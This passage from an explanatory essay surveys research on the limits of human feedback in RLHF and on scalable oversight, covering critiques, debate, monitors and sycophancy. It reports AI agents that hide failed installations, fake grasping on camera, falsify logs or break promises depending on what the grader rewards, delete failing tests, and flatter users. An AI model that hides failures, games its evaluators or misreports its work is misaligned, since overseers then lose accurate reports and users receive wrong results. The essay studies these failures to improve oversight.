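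Modelling individuals worked better. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict their ratings of another 50. Its average error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 when they gave it average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores. Few users would rate 100 requests, and no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would change the next day.

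When people understand a question differently, the natural remedy is to rewrite it. A developer could replace "Which reply is more helpful?" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity or, if a user's request is ambiguous, state what the user wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option for people with no opinion. Interviews with 10 to 20 evaluators could reveal which words they interpret differently.

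More precise instructions can also hide a stable disagreement among evaluators. If a developer tells evaluators to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, they will agree more often even though their own preferences haven't changed. The developer may have good reasons for this rule, but the labels will record the developer's preference for short answers rather than what the evaluators prefer.

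## When evaluators see only part of what the model did

Even attentive evaluators with settled preferences can give bad feedback if they can't see everything relevant to their judgment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

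Researchers call this problem partial observability, meaning the evaluator sees too little to tell whether the output is good. Repeated labels and consistency checks would not reveal it, because evaluators looking at the same flat picture make the same mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so evaluators could judge depth. This fix was simple, but someone first had to notice the trick and work out what information was missing.

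### How training comes to maximise a belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of the problem. A run s is the full sequence of states an agent passes through, and G(s) is its true total reward. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which runs could have produced it. The evaluator then scores the run by its average reward under that belief:

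G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over the possible runs s′

Evaluators compare runs as in the Bradley–Terry model, but with G_obs in place of the true reward. The reward model therefore learns G_obs, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs. The developer wanted a policy that maximizes J, the average of G.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and evaluators approve every run that reports no failure.

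| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 70 | 60 |
| Fails and reports it | 30 | 20 |
| Fails without reporting it | 0 | 20 |
| Evaluators approve | 70 | 80 |

Agent B is worse but gets more approval. If evaluators compare one run from each agent, B's run looks better in 63% of the pairs where the two look different. B needs to leave just over a quarter of its failures unreported to get more approval than A.

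Evaluators who knew from B's habits that only 60 of its 80 apparent successes were real could give each one 75% credit and arrive at the right average of 60%. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, a case they call unrealistic. Evaluators who cannot tell which agent produced a run can only discount every apparent success equally. Of the two agents' 150 apparent successes, 130 are real, so each gets 87% credit, and B still wins by 69 to 61.

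### Inflated results and costly proof

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the optimal one, which has the highest true average reward J. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate its runs by more on average than the optimal policy's and its J_obs is higher. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate its runs by less on average than the optimal policy's but its J is lower, which means the agent spends too much effort on looking good. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive.

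Agent B's unreported failures are an example of inflation. As an example of overjustification, suppose evaluators value an apparent success at 0.87, as above, but give full credit if the agent attaches a detailed proof. Suppose also that the proof wastes enough of the user's time to reduce the value by 0.1. Attaching it then raises the evaluator's score from 0.87 to 0.90 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.90, so training would favour attaching it.

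The paper's main theorem compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. Relative to the second policy, the first must show at least one of the two failures. The proof uses the fact that J_obs minus J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the second policy to the first raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows. That can happen only if the average overestimate rises or the average underestimate falls.

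The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that there is one evaluator with a fixed reward function who makes only the random errors in the Bradley–Terry model. Lang and colleagues accept that real people do not behave this way, but expect feedback from real people to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem gives no estimate of how large the failures will be.

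One of their examples shows that making evaluators more suspicious doesn't reliably fix the problem. An agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. It can run the installation command in a way that hides any error messages. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, which is worth 0, or it hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks the probability of a hidden failure is p values such a log at −6p. This is better than −5 unless p is above 83%, so the agent is rated higher for hiding a failure than for showing it unless evaluators are very suspicious.

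Now suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, and CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing properly. An attempt is worth −3.5 on average, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at −5.4. Training therefore favours attempting the installation and showing any errors, even though the attempt will probably fail.

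### Correcting for what evaluators believed

Evaluators' feedback may still be usable if the developer knows what they thought they saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain this with the robot hand. If an evaluator approves a clip because the hand seems to have grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence about the value of grasping. The developer should credit the approval to grasping, not to the hand's real position.

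Lang and colleagues worked out how much this correction can recover. With unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the developer learns the average reward the evaluator expects after each observation. Sometimes only one reward function fits these averages, apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best. In other cases several fit equally well, and more feedback of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

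The CUDA example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that hides errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback determines only their average value, 10. Both might be worth 10, or one might be worth −10 and the other 30. A developer who assigned 30 to hiding errors could train an agent to hide them every time, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

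Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators on the CUDA task and on a similar one in which the agent may install NumPy. By default, the NumPy installer logs only failures. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would prefer not to read it.

| Task | Evaluator's belief about silence | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
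| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure it hides a failure | Installs and hides errors | Installs and hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% sure it hides a failure | Tries to install with errors visible | Stops after the drivers (correct) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% sure it means success | Skips the installation | Installs with the short log (correct) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% sure it means success | Installs with the long log | Installs with the short log (correct) |

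The correction found the best policy in three of four cases, but the theory predicted ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and the researchers attributed the success in the second row to luck. The NumPy task has no ambiguity, and they proved that in such cases a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

A larger practical difficulty is that nobody forms a probability for every sequence of states that could have produced a log, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a few features that matter to the evaluator. In their coding example, these are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in the examples, the feedback is consistent even with a reward function that favours vulnerabilities. Adding one example where the evaluator does notice a vulnerability removes the ambiguity.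 The developer can find the value the evaluator places on vulnerabilities by subtracting the score of valid code the evaluator believed to be safe from the score of this example. This works even if the code believed to be safe was also vulnerable, as long as the developer knows that the evaluator missed the vulnerability.

The hard part is knowing what the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré prove that a developer can use a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs if it can represent everything in the true model and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they do not try this.

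### Showing outcomes and checking whole runs

Other researchers have tried to give the evaluator better information instead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who could not see the chatbot's table of product features. When evaluators gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' true benefit fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. One chatbot claimed two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When evaluators saw a simulated result of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and true benefit both rose.

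A language model played both the shopper and the evaluator during training, although Liang and colleagues also report better results in a study with human users. In this experiment, showing evaluators the feature table might have worked as well. Simulated outcomes would be more useful when even the chatbot cannot observe the result because it lies in the future, such as whether a student will regret choosing a course, since showing evaluators everything the chatbot observes would not help.

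In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written models of evaluators' beliefs do not carry over to open-ended work. They train a second language model, the monitor, to read the complete run and point out any deception. A separate verifier checks each claim against the record, and the agent loses reward for each claim the verifier confirms. Suppose each confirmed claim reduces Agent B's reward by as much as one success adds. Ignoring false accusations, the monitor would have to catch more than half of B's hidden failures for A to earn more reward than B.

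The researchers tested their method on role-playing, search questions and simulated web shopping, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report a 26% improvement over the best alternative at reducing deception in role-playing. Task success without deception improved by 15.3% on search and 39.8% on shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent, which is encouraging for supervising more capable systems. However, the monitor is a form of AI feedback, so the developer has to find out what it misses.

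### Agents that work for hours

A coding agent might work for six hours, run hundreds of commands, and hand over a program with a one-page summary. An evaluator who reads the summary and tries the program may not learn that the agent deleted a failing test or invented a result it could not obtain.

These papers offer little direct evidence about how much of such a run evaluators see. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users rated answers without seeing the web pages the model had read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on such feedback. Li, Liu and colleagues say that developers judge agents mainly by final outcomes, because people may lack the time and capacity to assess a whole run. Neither paper measures what paid evaluators open or read, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

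Summaries that the agent writes itself are also a harder case than log files. Lang and colleagues do not analyze AI systems that tell people the results of their own actions, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports a gain.

An agent's reports may also depend on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning, after giving them different beliefs about the grader. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much wider for the late version, which broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test on falsifying logs showed the same pattern. The experiment varied the model's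 beliefs about what the grader rewards, not about how much the grader sees, but it suggests that further training can make a model's honesty depend more on how it expects to be judged.

### Whether showing everything solves the problem

Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because evaluators can be shown everything the policy observes. That remedy suits the robot hand well, since a few lines on the screen supplied what was missing. But they also say that limited time, attention or care can produce "effective partial observability" even when the evaluator has full information, and for long runs this is the more important problem.

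Suppose the six-hour run leaves a log of 300,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes about 21 hours, and comparing two such runs takes 42. An evaluator with one hour for each run can read about 5% of the log. If the evidence of a hidden failure is in one short passage, and the evaluator reads passages at random, they will find it about 5% of the time. Agent B's approval then falls from 80% to 79%. Evaluators would have to find more than half of the hidden failures to put A ahead, which would take over ten hours of reading per run.

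Evaluators could read less if hidden failures carried heavier penalties. If the penalty for a hidden failure were eleven times the reward for a success, evaluators would need to find only 5% of hidden failures. But false accusations would carry the same penalty. Random labelling mistakes also limit how large a reward gap comparisons can teach, so the developer would probably have to add the penalty separately.

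Evaluators can also search the log for error messages, rerun the tests, or go straight to the riskiest steps. These methods could find far more failures than reading random parts of the log, but they depend on knowing what a hidden failure looks like, and training may favour whichever failures the search misses. Even reading the whole log won't help if the work is too difficult for the evaluator to judge.

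Lang and colleagues mention combining a few full reviews with many quicker partial ones. In the example, a full review of 50 of Agent B's apparent successes would find about 12 failures, and the developer could then lower B's approval rate from 80% to roughly 60%. With a sample that small, the corrected rate could easily be ten points too high or too low. The review would take about 1,000 hours of reading, and the developer would need to repeat it as training changed how often the agent hid its failures.

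## Tasks too difficult for evaluators to judge

An evaluator who doesn't know about a security weakness could approve code that contains it, even if the code is short and they study every line. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a study by Perry and colleagues. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that opens files only if they are in a folder called /safedir. The chatbot's function runs, works out the full path of the requested file, and opens the file only if the path begins with "/safedir". But "/safedir-private/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so the function will open files in a neighbouring folder too.

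RLHF relies on the premise that judging an output is easier than producing it, which is often true. People who couldn't write a good poem can still say which of two poems they prefer, and anyone can run a program that sorts a list and check the result. The premise fails when a flaw appears only in circumstances that nobody thinks to test, or when finding the flaw takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. For example, a programmer who knows that similarly named folders can cause a bug can write the safe version in a line or two, but one who doesn't know this won't write the safe version or notice that it is missing. Judging can even be harder than producing. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem from scratch.

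Outputs also become harder for evaluators to judge as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for evaluators to spot.

### What experts agree on

Casper and colleagues relied on two studies from 2022 to argue that some tasks are too difficult for evaluators to judge. Saunders and colleagues found that evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model, and Perry and colleagues found that people missed security flaws in code they wrote with an AI assistant. The models in those studies are long obsolete, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes are probably harder to find, so the share that evaluators miss could have risen or fallen.

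More recent studies mostly measure whether experts agree with each other. For *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each item on a rubric, across 101 professional tasks. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.59, which would mean they agreed on 79% of items if the answers met half of them. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts matched an automated judge's marks 80.1% of the time, but this doesn't measure how often the experts agreed with each other.

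The rubrics made these tasks easier, because someone had already decided what a good answer should contain. Experts who gave an overall verdict agreed less. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small exploratory study, reports no agreement between two experts' ratings of overall quality (an intraclass correlation of −0.15). Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of agent being compared. Three experts who rated a maternal-health assistant for *MATRI* (2026) agreed moderately on whether its answers were correct (a weighted kappa of 0.45) and hardly at all on how well it communicated (0.14). On executive decision tasks, the evaluators in *EuroExec* (2026) agreed more closely when they filled in a checklist than when they ranked answers by preference, which is the kind of judgment RLHF usually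 relies on.

These agreement figures don't measure how often the experts were right, since people who make the same mistake also agree. Measuring accuracy requires outputs with known errors, which is one reason McAleese and colleagues inserted errors deliberately.

### Critiques written by a model

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. One of the simplest is to have a model write a critique of the output for the evaluator to read before judging. For the file function, a critique might point to the line that compares the paths and mention similarly named folders. The evaluator can then create such a folder and test that specific claim in a minute, instead of searching for an unknown flaw.

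OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. OpenAI then used their ratings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

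McAleese and colleagues compared how well CriticGPT and human reviewers found bugs planted in code. The reviewers came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, followed by lack of specialist knowledge and then the difficulty of the bugs. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much effort people put into a review rather than what they are able to judge.

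The results were less dramatic for bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. The research paper reports that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, while OpenAI's announcement gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. Whichever comparison is correct, the preference partly reflects the critiques' style.

CriticGPT also made trivial complaints and sometimes described bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also invented more. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program, added a bonus to each critique's reward model score for every passage it flagged, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus makes the critic find more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

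Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. These teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms. A second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledges that evaluators sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about a bug that wasn't there.

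False alarms become a bigger problem as serious bugs become rarer. Suppose a critic catches 80% of serious bugs and wrongly reports a serious bug in 20% of sound programs. If 10 programs in 100 have a serious bug, the critic flags 8 of them and 18 sound ones, so about 69% of its alarms are false. If a better model leaves a serious bug in only 2 programs in 100, that share rises to about 92%. An evaluator who can test each claim loses only time, but one who has to trust the critic will reject a lot of good code.

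### Showing evidence without a verdict

A critique usually combines evidence, reasoning and a conclusion, and these can affect the reader differently. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested them separately. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and careful human evaluators had already labelled the 1,918 sentences used. People recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7%.

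The fact-checker also gave a confidence score for each sentence, and it was much less reliable when that score was low. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output, with about 72 participants in each condition. On the 280 difficult sentences, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. Only showing people the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations improved accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. When people also saw its reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to as much as 86% on the sentences it judged correctly but fell below that of unassisted participants on the sentences it got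 wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. With quotations alone, people were more accurate than unassisted participants when the fact-checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong.

With more votes on each sentence, people who saw the quotations brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The comparison with 89.3% is not entirely fair, because earlier participants could return for the later experiment with the benefit of practice. In a still later round, people had improved so much that the combined accuracy reached 90.3% without any assistance. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. A laboratory with experienced evaluators might therefore gain nothing from assistance that works well for beginners, and would have to keep testing whether it still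 helps.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. For example, if one model claims that a file function is safe, its opponent could point out that the function might also affect a similarly named folder, which the evaluator can test.

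*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier evidence on debate as mixed. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, because the debaters could then quote the relevant passages. Without a hidden text, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

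Their own experiments did not use hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each model had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading one debate, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Other participants took part in a consultancy, in which a single model argued for one of the two statements and was assigned the false one half the time.

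| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to rule out that they were guessing after the debate. People who began at 41% would be expected to improve just by guessing. The consultancy group began ten points higher and so had less room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the groups afterwards could easily be due to chance. A larger pool, which includes people who read a debate before a group discussion, was right 61% of the time, which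 is better evidence that debate helps.

A developer could get more accurate judgments from debates by using only the answers people were confident in. In the larger pool, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Voting also seems more useful than discussion. Groups that discussed a debate after reading it were no more accurate afterwards (62%) than before (63%).

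### Dividing a judgment among specialists

Sometimes nobody can judge a whole answer, but several people can each judge part of it. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's illness but can rule out heart disease. They show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

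Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialty. The developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the diagnosis from that specialty is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the full answer. If the specialist says no, the developer knows only that one option is wrong. Random selection makes each of the three wrong options equally likely to be the one ruled out, so a wrong answer from the AI system will match the ruled-out option a third of the time. If the system's answers match it in 10% of cases, about 30% of its answers are wrong. The general formula for K options is:

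estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here q is the share of cases where the system's answer is not the ruled-out option. With four options and q = 0.9, the formula gives 0.7.

A partial answer contains less information than a full one, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A partial labels to match the precision of one full label, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, this is about 3.9 partial labels with four options and about 12.4 with ten. Partial labels may still be worth collecting if no one can give the full answer.

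The formula is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the "no" answers in the example wrongly ruled out the true diagnosis, q would fall to 0.87 and the estimated accuracy to 61%, nine points too low. The method also requires a list of options that divides neatly between specialties, which a long report or a program doesn't have. Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial benchmarks as a proof of concept, and used its estimates to choose between designs for an AI agent. The estimates provide training feedback about a system's overall accuracy, whereas ordinary RLHF requires judgments of which of two replies is better.

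### Steps that people can check

A developer could also reward the model for writing answers as steps that an evaluator can verify. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related protocol in which a person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The model's persuasiveness should then not affect whether the person accepts the answer.

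If each check has a 20% chance of passing a false claim, three independent checks will all pass it only 0.8% of the time. But evaluators' checks may not be independent. An evaluator who doesn't know about similarly named folders could test the file function with three ordinary paths and get the right result each time. Rewarding only checkable answers could also discourage good work that can't be broken into steps.

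Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this kind of help with people, though the model had not learned to make its answers checkable. They asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and explanation for each question, and knew that the model was usually right. Its actual accuracy was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 wrote. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of two Lojban verbs.

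Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first wave of 67 participants, the list seemed to make people slightly worse (72% against 74%). One reason may be the quality of the suggestions, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The researchers also suggest that working through the list distracted people from their own thinking.

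Searching online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may trust the conclusion too. In the study's second wave, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this rise in confidence.

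Ten more people answered the same questions without AI help and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten is too small a sample to show that the AI's answers made people less accurate, but there is no sign in the results that seeing them helped.

### Beating simple trust in the model

In a companion to the experiment with freelancers, 192 people could question the model directly. Each person answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on three of them. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

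Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The researchers found no overall benefit, but in an exploratory comparison, the arguments made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong. The freelancers' lists of points to check had no such effect.

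I think comparing evaluators with someone who always trusts the model is a necessary test, but it can understate the value of human feedback. A reward model learns from the difference between how often evaluators approve good answers and how often they approve bad ones. Someone who always trusts the model is right on 75% of these questions, but the reward model learns nothing from their feedback because they approve every answer. The published figures imply that Recchia and colleagues' participants agreed with the model on about 82% of the questions it got right and up to 62% of those it got wrong. They were less accurate than someone who always trusted the model, but their judgments contained some information about which answers were correct.

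The participants' judgments were not very informative, and they would be less so with a better model. If the model were right 95% of the time and people judged as they did here, they would reject about 17 right answers and 2 wrong ones in every 100, so about nine in ten rejections would be mistaken. Participants answered correctly 72 times when the model's initial answer was wrong, but in 20 of those conversations the model had switched to supporting the right answer, so the success had little to do with their judgment. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. A more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to catch.

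Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential positive result from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The reanalysis found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered what they already knew and trusted the model on the rest, which would work less well as models learn the things people know. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants did this.

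At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method, with human judges and a modern frontier model, did better than consulting a model that chooses its own answer. Carro and colleagues' debates are not such a test, because their consultant had to defend the false statement half the time. Jain and colleagues come closer, with a combination of people and AI that scored 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI fact-checker alone. However, the gain came mainly from finding the sentences on which people could still do better than the AI.

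### Whether laboratories use these methods

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. The nearest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's statement in June 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling, but this does not show that assisted labels ever trained a released model. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless", but that is not evidence that OpenAI changed how it collects new data.

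The claim is therefore consistent with what OpenAI has said about CriticGPT. It is weak evidence that laboratories don't use these methods, because they publish little about how their evaluators work. Whether they use them also depends partly on what counts as scalable oversight. A laboratory that shows evaluators a model's comments may regard this as an ordinary feature of its software and never describe it that way.

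Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. If they are right, laboratories may have moved on without solving the problem of how to help people judge difficult work.

### Whether assisted judgment is still human feedback

Casper and colleagues classify this problem as fundamental because human cognitive capacity is limited. Critiques and debates don't remove this limit. OpenAI concedes that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex task. Such help may also fail to keep pace with the models it is meant to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.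 Recchia and colleagues describe the same study's debates more favourably, saying that judges did equally well against stronger debaters, but they note that the questions did not get harder.

The counterargument is that a person who reads a critique before choosing a response is still giving human feedback. The reward model learns from the person's choice in the usual way, and people have long used tools to judge difficult work. A programmer who runs a test, for example, still decides whether to accept the code. On this view, Casper and colleagues identified a limit on unaided judgment, which better tools can raise without replacing RLHF.

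This is persuasive when the evaluator can check what the helper says, as with the similarly named folder, but much less so when the evaluator has to take the helper's word for it. The label then records the helper's opinion, much like one copied from a chatbot. Developers could measure how often evaluators defer in this way by occasionally giving them a critique with a planted error, or by applying Zhang and colleagues' test for copied labels.

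Evaluators may also be limited in different ways when judging facts and when stating preferences. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want. An evaluator who can't tell whether a proof is valid can still say whether the explanation was clear, or whether they would accept the risks of a proposed drug trial. But many preferences depend on facts. An evaluator who preferred the flawed file function to a safe version would be mistaken about the code, because nobody who understood the flaw would prefer it.

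Researchers have trouble determining experimentally which tasks are too difficult for evaluators, because they need correct answers to score the evaluators' judgments. They usually get these answers by giving non-experts problems that experts have already solved. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the two groups'. It shows whether help can bring non-experts closer to expert performance. Applying the results to tasks that no expert can judge assumes that the same help will still work there.

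## Answers that win approval without being better

An evaluator's weaknesses do more damage once a model trains on that evaluator's judgments. Someone who tends to believe confident writing will wrongly approve a certain share of any fixed set of answers, and that share should stay roughly the same. But training changes the answers, because the reward model learns to score confident ones higher and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot write more of them. The evaluator then approves more wrong answers without having become any more gullible.

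Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and evaluators approve all of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones (their false positive rate). They then approve 70.5% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and the false positive rate rises to 65%, approval rises to 82.5%, although half of the answers are still wrong. At the old false positive rate, the chatbot would have to answer about 70% of the questions correctly to get the same approval. When the questions are hard, learning to sound right may be much easier than learning to be right, and a chatbot can do so without any intention to mislead.

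### Confidence, length and formatting

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of confident wording. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each text, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

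Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary texts, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), but the hidden instructions are better evidence than this correlation, which proves little alone because a good answer may also sound more confident. The researchers treated their own judgments as the truth, and they concede that these were not strictly unbiased.

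Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. In a related test, the researchers included replies to a different request, and crowdworkers gave these the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also rated them as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression apparently affected their ratings of factuality, so replacing a single preference with separate questions may not fully remove the bias.

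Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score, but the two models differ in many other ways. Two of the three researchers also worked for Cohere, which makes Command.

Length is harder to fault, because longer answers are often better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on Stack Exchange votes wrote long replies of reduced quality. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty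 style, but people usually did not prefer its answers.

There is even less evidence that formatting wins approval without making answers better. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluators often disagree about formatting, but preferring bullet points is legitimate. The preference becomes a weakness only if neat formatting leads evaluators to overlook mistakes, which the study did not measure.

### The taste for agreement

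Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five chatbots they tested. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user expressed doubt, it apologised and changed its answer to India.

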